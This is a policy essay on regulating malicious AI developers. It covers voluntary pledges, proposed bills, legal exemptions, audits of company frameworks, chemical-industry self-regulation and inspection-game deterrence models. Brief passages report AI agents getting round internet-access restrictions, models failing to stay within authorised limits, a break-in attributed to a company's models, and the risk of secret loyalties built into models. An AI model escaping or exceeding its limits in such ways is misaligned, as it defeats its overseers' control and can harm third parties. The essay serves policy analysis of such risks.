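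This pledge is stronger than most earlier ones because it includes an outside check. But it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A board committee and an auditor could in principle catch a chief executive who was building a secret loyalty into a model, although each company chooses its own auditor and committee. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, FBI and CIA would catch people who used frontier models for harm, which leaves malicious users and developers to the police and intelligence services.

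Commentators on the commitment disagree partly about whether companies should supervise themselves at all. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but considers other questions unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is less warm and sums up the companies' terms as "police yourselves".

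The White House has since given the companies until 31 December 2026 to set up the internal teams and outside evaluations, and until 31 January 2027 to set up the internal controls and board committees, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. LaCasse describes these deadlines as binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Without a legal consequence, the commitment is still voluntary in the sense used here.

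American agencies have published other voluntary guidance. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) lists ten practices, issued on 16 October, for responding when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions during training or testing. These practices address accidents, so a company that wants its agents to attack something has no reason to follow them.

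The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy conferences, drew them up after King Charles III met AI leaders in Scotland in September. LaCasse names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. Under the ten principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that they also mention "potential existential risks". LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding, but IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They are less specific than the White House commitment, and much closer to the guidelines of 2017 to 2019 than to a rule. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a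 global agreement on AI ready for the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but has so far only announced that aim.

### Proposals before Congress

Several federal bills would turn parts of these pledges into law. Tam describes bipartisan proposals for independent audits, incident reports, evaluation before release, and ways to suspend a dangerous system, none of which Congress had passed by late November 2026. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) dates two proposals to the same week of June 2026: OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, and a draft of the Great American AI Act from Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat.

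Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft that resembles the state laws, with tests, published safety plans, reports on new models, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports to the Department of Commerce. It would also require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

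The draft would also let the government stop a model before it did any harm, but only if the department persuaded a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable risk of disaster in the near future. The draft defines a disaster as losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incidents.

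Anthropic based the draft on its policy framework, which would cover a company with very large models if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a rich company that sells nothing, which the revenue tests in the state laws leave out, but neither test would cover a small group.

The prospects of all these bills are uncertain. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. LaCasse expects new debates in the Congress that begins in January 2027, under Democratic leadership.

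### Exclusions in the texts

The AI Act's widest exclusion is for AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the wording given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. It applies to public and private bodies alike, so an arms company has the same exemption as a ministry. A system that also has civilian uses still falls under the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* explains that the legislators considered public international law a more suitable framework for military and defence matters. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, objects that national security is hard to distinguish in practice from public security, which is the ordinary business of the police.

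Other governments made similar choices. South Korea exempts AI used only for defence or national security, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. China's interim measures do not cover military systems because these are not offered to the public.

Research is the next large exclusion. The European Commission states that the AI Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before a system or model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, adds that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models at that stage. Legislators wanted to spare experiments the paperwork, and most research models never reach the public. But a malicious developer may never intend to market a model, and could keep it in this category until the day of use. California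 is stricter, since its definition of a frontier developer applies from the start of training. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 exempted universities when they do academic research.

Open-source developers are partly exempt in Europe. A company that releases a general-purpose model under a free licence and publishes its parameters need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for other businesses. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and it loses the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. California makes no exception for open-weight models above its threshold.

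The rules on people who alter such models matter more for malicious development. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁴, and retraining a model for a new purpose usually takes a tiny fraction of that. California adds the compute used for later changes to the compute used for the original training. On one reading, anyone who retrains an open-weight model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would become a frontier developer, though the penalty clause would still not apply to them without $500 million in revenue.

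### Four developers compared

The table shows how these rules apply to four invented cases. The large company trains models using more than 10²⁶ operations, earns more than $500 million a year and sells in Europe and the United States. The ten-person firm sells a small, specialised model for customer service while secretly preparing a version for mass fraud. The criminal group retrains an open-weight model to help break into computers and does not sell the result. The military programme builds a system only for its own forces.

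| Developer | AI-specific rule before harm occurs | General criminal law | Who would have to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | EU duties for models with systemic risk; SB 53; the RAISE Act and SB 315 from January 2027 | Computer-crime, fraud and weapons offences, if prosecutors can prove the required state of mind | The company itself, its staff, outside evaluators, or the European Commission and state officials who read its reports |
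| Ten-person firm with a hidden harmful aim | No frontier duties; perhaps a duty to label output or tell customers that they are dealing with AI | Fraud, attempt and conspiracy; in Britain, making a program or data for use in computer crime | An employee, investor, customer or supplier of computing, since no frontier regulator expects a report |
| Criminal group altering an open-weight model | In practice none for the group; the original developer may have had to assess the risks before release | The same offences as for the firm, and unauthorised access once an attack begins | An informant or undercover officer beforehand; otherwise a victim or security company |
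| State military programme | None in the laws above; the state may have military rules of its own | Domestic and military law, which the state itself controls; international law on war crimes; foreign prosecutions of individuals | Legislators or inspectors with access to secret work, or a foreign intelligence service |

The ten-person firm could come under more rules if it changed its business. If it sold a general-purpose model in Europe, it would have to provide the basic documentation despite its size, because the EU chapter has no revenue test. The AI Act also bans a short list of practices for companies of every size, including systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. The fine can be up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But owners who meant to commit fraud would already be risking prison, so the ban adds little deterrence unless it leads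 someone to examine the firm.

The law deals with the criminal group mainly by regulating the company that released the original model. If that model posed systemic risk, the company had to assess how others might misuse it and reduce the danger before putting it on the European market. Once people have downloaded the model, neither the company nor the regulator has much control over their copies.

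General criminal law can apply to the large company too. Duball reports that a class action in San Francisco alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-access statute in the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs could name a defendant because OpenAI's part in the incident was public. In the other three cases, finding out who built the system might take up most of the investigation.

### Two views of the gap

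Supporters of thresholds regard much of this gap as intentional. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says the threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with tests of capability. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that only a handful of companies were then developing models with systemic risk. A regulator can get to know that few companies well. If it had to read reports from every small firm that trained a model, it would have less time for the companies whose mistakes could do the most damage, and small firms would have to pay for audits designed for companies as large as Google.

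This is a good argument for a compute threshold in a law about accidents at frontier companies. It is less convincing for a revenue threshold, because revenue shows how easily a company can afford to comply rather than what its model can do.

Critics reply that compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. Opponents of SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, warned that a fixed threshold could eventually cover routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An altered open-weight model is a simpler example, since its user gains capabilities that someone else paid to create.

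The criticism applies more strongly to people who intend harm. A gang or an apocalyptic sect has more reason to hide than a publicly traded company and is much less likely to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. States have the resources to exceed that threshold, but legislators have explicitly exempted their military work. The laws therefore place the most duties on developers whom officials could already find.

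Lower thresholds alone would not expose hidden projects. The ten-person firm could register as a maker of customer-service software, and the criminal group would not register at all. A wider duty to register would still help police, because failure to register is easier to prove than intent to cause harm. They could act against a suspicious project before they had evidence of its purpose. But every honest start-up and hobbyist above the new thresholds would also have to register, and some would break the law without knowing it existed.

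Legislators could instead put duties on suppliers of computing power. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity, but it had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. Such a duty depends less on the developer's honesty and falls on far fewer companies. It would still miss developers who owned their machines, and a group retraining a small model might look much like any other customer.

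## Experiments and audits of voluntary rules

Much of what governments and the public ask of AI developers is still voluntary, so it matters whether voluntary rules change what developers do. Researchers have tested a code of ethics on programmers and have compared companies' pledges with what those companies publish. Neither method shows how a company would have behaved without a voluntary commitment. The best evidence on that question comes from the chemical industry, where researchers could compare members of a voluntary scheme with non-members.

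### A code of ethics in front of programmers

Hagendorff's view that guidelines seldom affect decisions was based partly on an experiment with the ACM's code. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave a questionnaire to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. All imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, while the others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

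The participants then chose what they would do in 11 short scenarios. Seven came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on a web forum and four from an earlier study of corporate codes. Each scenario offered two actions and the option of being unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario, among either students or professionals. The result held when they left out two students who showed no sign of having read the code.

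One vignette resembled the Volkswagen case, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. According to the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics were apparently willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

This is fair evidence that showing people a code has no large immediate effect on what they say they would do, but it can't rule out a small one. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would usually have failed to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in those choosing the more ethical action. The control group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to a general appeal.

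What people say they would do is also only a rough guide to what they actually do. Participants in the experiment faced no deadline, impatient manager or risk of losing their job, and a code may help most under those pressures by giving an employee grounds to refuse an order. But people may describe themselves as more principled than they are. The participants were software developers in general, so the result applies to people who train AI models only by analogy.

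Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no significant effect. They also cite a 1996 study by Harrington, which looked at behavior closer to deliberate harm. She found that codes did little to deter information systems employees from misuse such as breaking into computers or writing viruses, and that a tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

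McNamara and colleagues did find one difference that their experiment had not created. None of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal in the vignette would have written the software, whereas some of the other students would. Perhaps students learn more from a well-known case than from a list of principles. But the experiment did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, and students who follow such news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

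### The White House pledges

The pledges list specific actions, so outsiders can look for evidence of each one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers the fifteen companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outside experts test its models for dangerous behaviour, and searched for evidence in what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

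The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge partly described what these companies were already doing. Without scores from before July 2023, nobody can tell how much the pledge changed their behavior.

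The companies scored highest, at 92%, on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many received the points automatically because they made no models that generate sound or images.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the commitment that matters most for the risk from malicious developers. Whoever steals a frontier model's weights gets a model that may have cost a fortune to train, and can alter it as freely as an open-weight model.

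Wang and colleagues report the average score for weight security as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company, which is listed among eleven companies with a score of zero in the introduction but has full marks in the detailed table. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing that satisfied any of the three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Anthropic was the only AI developer near the frontier to earn the point for insider threats.

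A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights, though it may still have done so. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. They also have good reason to keep some of it secret, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. Some of the signatories hardly developed models at all, and Meta, which also scored zero, let anyone download its main models. Still, at least one company earned each of the three points, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security without revealing how to defeat it.

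High scores are uncertain for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues relied on companies' own statements and did not inspect any premises. A company with good security that published nothing about it would score worse than a company that described its mediocre security well. The audit is better evidence about openness than about safety. Its main practical recommendation is that future commitments should let the public verify whether companies have kept them.

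### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because companies agreed to publish a document by a set date. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that they were to publish their risk thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. At the time of that summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, found that most of the sixteen original signatories had not fully met the commitment.

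More companies published frameworks later. By December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American AI evaluator METR, included frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had agreed to the commitments. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices.

A company can keep the simplest part of the promise by publishing a framework, but the framework may commit it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the French non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher assessed each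 criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%, while the median was 18%.

These scores are so low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, and Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspiration. A fairer comparison may be with the best provisions that AI companies have already adopted. A company that copied the strongest version of each provision from its competitors would score 54%, three times the median.

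The companies lost many points for vague wording. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its commitments. Vague wording also weakens laws such as California's, which penalises large developers for departing from their own frameworks, because a vague framework commits them to little.

The frameworks were also weak against misconduct by a company's own leaders. Seven of the 12 did not mention internal audits of AI risk, and nine scored 10% or less on oversight by a board risk committee. None promised that outside evaluators could publish their findings without interference. OpenAI's framework was stronger than most here because it lets the board reverse management's decisions. An executive who wanted to build a secret loyalty into a model would face few documented obstacles at most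 of the other companies, although some may have internal controls they have not made public.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies can do more or less than their documents say. They report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its tests, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattack skills, and the final framework left the thresholds out. SaferAI is not fully independent, since it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that ranked third.

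The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, grades companies on a wider range of evidence. For its December 2025 index, a panel of academics and governance experts examined public material and survey answers from five of the eight companies, according to Fortune (2025). The summer 2026 edition had six categories, including risk assessment, governance and current harms (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). None of the nine companies scored above a C+, and a grade does not certify how safely a particular model performs (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026).

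The table compares these results. The first column covers evidence up to the end of 2024, and the second draws on the frameworks that SaferAI reviewed in 2025.

| Company | White House commitments | Published safety framework | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Fourth of nine |
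| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None published | F |

The same company can score 77% in one column and 20% in the next because the auditors used different criteria. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any adequate evidence of an action, whereas Stelling and colleagues required firm and detailed promises about future risks. The rankings are more consistent than the scores, and Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three audits. But all three give some credit for disclosure, so their agreement may partly reflect which companies publish most.

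### What happened in the chemical industry

Unlike auditors of AI companies, researchers who studied American chemical companies could check those companies' statements against a register of harm. Since 1987, federal law has required factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Researchers could use these reports to compare companies that joined Responsible Care, a voluntary scheme, with companies that did not.

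The chemical industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the scheme's ten principles and six codes of practice. Each company set its own targets, as in the Seoul commitments, and assessed its own progress. No outsider had to certify the result until 2002.

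King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each factory's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the amount expected from a factory of that size and type. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the industry association. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, though this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. They found no sign that membership made companies improve faster. Up to the time of the study, the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet its requirements.

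The comparison is difficult because companies chose whether to join. The scheme would look less effective than it was if companies with the worst problems joined to get help, and more effective if companies joined when they were about to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 factories from 1988 to 2001.

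Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared factories whose membership in Responsible Care depended on pressures at the company's other factories, to separate the effect of the scheme from the reasons for joining it. For example, if local rules force a company to cut pollution in New Jersey, joining the scheme costs it less. Its Louisiana factory is then more likely to be a member, although the New Jersey rules give the company no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. On average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher at members' factories than at comparable ones outside the scheme.

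The method makes the debatable assumption that what a company learns at one factory does not help it clean up another. But two studies with different methods failed to find the benefit that the scheme promised. The industry's own account, the American Chemistry Council's *Measuring Our Progress to Enhance Our Performance*, says that members have tracked and reported their performance for more than 20 years. But the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in the period that King and Lenox studied, so members could truthfully report progress that the scheme did not cause.

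Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three dangers for industry self-regulation: adverse selection, where poor performers join to improve their image; moral hazard, where members neglect duties that nobody checks; and free riding, where companies enjoy the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. All three could arise with AI pledges, particularly because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions more easily than how carefully a company tests a model.

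Voluntary schemes can work better when an authority backs them. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that Joseph Rees studied and judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care and could report its findings to the government's nuclear regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The EU's power to order a model's withdrawal could similarly support AI companies' promises, but only if officials learn about problems.

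### Promises and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework that had earned the highest score from SaferAI, nine months after issuing it. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

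A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its competitors continue, less careful companies may end up with the most advanced models. But a promise to pause is most valuable when competitors are close, because a company is then most tempted to continue, and the new policy makes an exception for that situation. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards.

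The companies nevertheless stopped some work later in the year. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access. Reuters reported the same month, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

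These decisions are evidence that AI companies will sometimes give up speed for safety without a law forcing them to. They are weaker evidence that written pledges work. OpenAI's first pause came after its models had attacked another company, when it also had to think about lawsuits, regulators and its reputation. The withheld release is more encouraging, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public could use the model. But the companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume. A pledge with a clear threshold would have let outsiders know in advance what should happen and complain if it did not.

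All of these pauses concerned models that were escaping their makers' control, which no ordinary company wants. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if its leaders wanted the dangerous behaviour.

### Developers who never sign

None of this evidence covers malicious developers directly. The programmers in the ACM experiment agreed to answer questions about ethics, and 100 of the 105 professionals thought ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation. Wang and colleagues studied companies that had made promises at the White House. SaferAI scored only companies that had published a framework, so even large developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were missing. A criminal group or a covert state project would not appear in any of these samples, so even perfect scores for every signatory would not show what either was doing.

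Signing voluntary rules is not good evidence of harmless intentions either. Responsible Care attracted companies that polluted more than others in their line of business, and King and Lenox suggest that membership could serve as a "smoke screen". A company with a hidden harmful aim might likewise sign an AI pledge to look respectable, if nobody checked whether it kept the pledge.

Supporters of voluntary commitments can reply that signatories still affect what malicious developers can do. Few criminal groups could train a frontier model from scratch, so most would have to steal one, download one, or pay a company for access and adapt its model through the company's service. Signatories can prevent some thefts by guarding their weights. They can also test models before releasing the weights and hold back dangerous ones, and check customers and refuse suspicious ones. Weight security makes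 up a small share of the White House indicators, but it deserves more attention than that because it can obstruct people who never made the commitments.

This reply is convincing for each company's own models, but a malicious developer needs only one supplier and can choose the least careful. The signatories' average score therefore matters less than the practices of the least careful company with a sufficiently capable model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to companies on three continents: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover much besides security and release decisions, so they do not show which company is the easiest source of a dangerous model. But DeepSeek and Mistral publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter even if OpenAI and Anthropic keep their promises.

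## Models of rule-breaking that is hard to detect

There is no register of hidden AI projects like the one for factory emissions, so researchers cannot count them or compare how many appear under different rules. Economists and mathematicians have instead built simple models of how people decide whether to break a rule when they might not be caught. Researchers can use these models to estimate how likely detection must be before a penalty affects that decision, but not to predict how often developers will cheat.

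### When breaking a rule pays

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Becker (1968) assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of the same time and resources. He counted psychological rewards as well as income, so his approach also covers offenders who are not after money.

Suppose a developer gains b from breaking a rule undetected. If somebody detects the violation, which happens with probability p, the developer loses the gain and pays a penalty F. The average result of breaking the rule is therefore (1 − p)b − pF. A developer who cares only about this average will break the rule when it is positive, which is when p is below b/(b + F).

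If the gain is 10 and the legal penalty is 50, this threshold is 10/60, or one in six. If the developer has only broken a public pledge, and the damage to its reputation is 2, the threshold is 10/12, or five in six. Outsiders would therefore have to detect broken pledges five times as often as broken laws to have the same effect. In practice they will probably detect them less often, because a broken pledge is not grounds for a search warrant.

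The condition also applies outside crime. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for a state tempted to violate a disarmament treaty it has signed.

Becker's formula is slightly different, because his offender pays the penalty but keeps the gain even if caught. The threshold is then b/F, which is one in five for a penalty of 50. A penalty of 2 would never deter this offender, since even certain detection leaves a profit of 8. Becker's version fits gains that a court can hardly take back, such as a lead over competitors that a company won by skipping safety tests. The other version fits gains that a court can confiscate, such as the proceeds of fraud.

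The laws now in force give very different thresholds for how likely detection must be to deter a violation. Consider a company that would save 10 million, in dollars or euros, by skipping a required test, but would lose this saving if a regulator found out. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. If the company has an annual turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is €300 million, and the threshold falls to about 3%. These figures are rough, because regulators may impose less than the maximum, and lawsuits or lost customers may add to the cost. But they suggest that the Californian fine would do little by itself to deter a large company, while the European one could work even if officials missed most violations.

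### Certainty, severity and people who fear neither

According to the formula, legislators can make up for poor detection with harsher punishment. This can save money, because police and inspectors are expensive, whereas a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them extremely severely. He also saw that this might fail, because juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is too harsh, and offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the sentence.

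*Deterrence*, a review chapter by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes from evidence on actual offenders that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of what follows. In Florida, for example, offending did not fall noticeably when young people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either. Under California's "three strikes" law, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people who faced a very long sentence for their next serious offence, but the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

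Detection still has to lead to something unpleasant to deter people. In one experiment that Nagin describes, people paid overdue court fines when they faced an imminent threat of prison, even for a short time. He also suggests that arrest can itself be a punishment, because friends, family and employers may think less of the person whatever the court decides. This gives some support to pledges, since an executive with a good reputation has a lot to lose if exposed. Not all criminologists accept that severity matters so little. Some attribute that finding to statistical models that treat certainty and severity as separate influences, although the theory multiplies one by the other.

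Nagin's main evidence comes from individuals, many of them young, rather than from companies. A company whose lawyers calculate the expected fine may respond to the severity of a penalty more than a car thief does. Even so, relying on very large fines to make up for rare detection would be risky.

Realistic penalties would not deter some developers. For an apocalyptic sect that expects to die, F is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. A leader who hopes to seize a country ignores the penalty because he values success far more. If he values success at 10,000 and failure at −50, only a detection rate above 99.5% would deter him. A state that develops AI in secret for its own army may not face any court.

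Detection can still reduce the harm done by developers who fear no punishment, provided it comes early enough. If the authorities find 60% of such projects before anyone uses the system, they can stop those projects even though they have deterred no one. Finding the same 60% only after an attack may let them catch the culprits, but it will not have prevented that attack. For these developers, the timing of detection therefore matters far more than the size of the fine.

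### When the inspector has a choice too

So far the probability of detection has been a fixed number, but it depends partly on how often an inspector chooses to inspect. An inspection game is a model in which an inspector with limited resources chooses whether to inspect and the other party chooses whether to comply. Much of the early work on these games dates from the Cold War, when American and Soviet negotiators needed to know how a treaty might be monitored.

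*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) allows for inspections that miss violations. The overall chance of detection is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance that it finds the violation. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, the overall chance must reach one in six to remove the expected gain from cheating. If an inspection finds a violation half the time, this requires inspecting one case in three.

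Now suppose that an inspection finds a violation only one time in ten. Even if the inspector visits every developer, a cheat keeps the gain of 10 in nine cases out of ten and pays the penalty of 50 in the other, for an average profit of 4. The inspector cannot make more visits, so either the inspector needs a better method or legislators need to raise the penalty above 90. Researchers would have to measure whether real methods find closer to one violation in two or one in ten.

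Repeated inspections can help if the violation continues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a work on data protection, describes an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit, but almost 69% over three. Two inspections that each find one violation in ten would together find 19%, just above the threshold of one in six. This works only if each inspection has an independent chance of finding the violation. If inspectors miss a project because it is in a building they don't know about, they will miss it again next year.

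Inspectors also respond to incentives. If every developer complied, inspection would be a waste of money, but if inspectors stopped, some developers would start to cheat. The result is an equilibrium in which some developers cheat and inspectors check some of the time. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives a simple version in which each inspection has a cost to the inspector and each detected crime earns a reward. The crime rate is then the cost divided by the reward, so a cost of 3 and a reward of 30 give a rate of 10%. Raising the penalty doesn't change this rate and only allows the inspector to check less often.

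This odd result depends on who receives the fine. In the version that Kolokoltsov and colleagues use, the inspector collects it, so a larger fine makes inspection more worthwhile and reduces cheating. An AI regulator's staff would not normally keep the fines, so the simple version is perhaps the better guide. It implies that legislators who want fewer violations should consider whether the regulator has the budget and motivation to look for them, as well as how large its fines can be.

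Avenhaus applies a similar model to ticket inspectors in Munich. The best share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, and he reports that the city's figures roughly matched this. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. A developer who learns how an inspectorate works could gain a similar advantage.

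An inspector can do better by announcing a policy in advance and sticking to it. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods, and the other party can count them. If the inspector credibly commits to the best random schedule, the other party obeys the law as long as some visits remain. After the last visit, a developer in that position has no reason to delay breaking the rules.

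In all of these games, the inspector knows whom to inspect. That is a reasonable assumption for a registered frontier developer or a treaty member with declared data centres. But a criminal group unknown to the inspector has zero chance of being inspected until an informant, a supplier or an intelligence service draws attention to it.

### How the number of developers matters

Deterrence concerns a single developer's choice, but a society with many developers also has to worry about the ones who aren't deterred. If each developer independently has a 1% chance of acting maliciously, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of developers. That chance is 4.9% for five developers and 99.3% for 500. The 1% is invented, and nobody has good evidence for the true figure. If it were 0.01%, 500 developers would pose about the same risk as five do at 1%.

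Even good detection can leave a substantial risk when there are many developers. Suppose that the authorities stop nine in ten malicious projects in time. Each of the 500 developers then has a 0.1% chance of starting a malicious project that the authorities fail to stop, and the chance that at least one does is still 39%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage one project can do, since a society can survive many frauds but might not survive one engineered pandemic.

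The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most technologies so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day people may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. In such a world, the very few people who want to destroy a city could do it.

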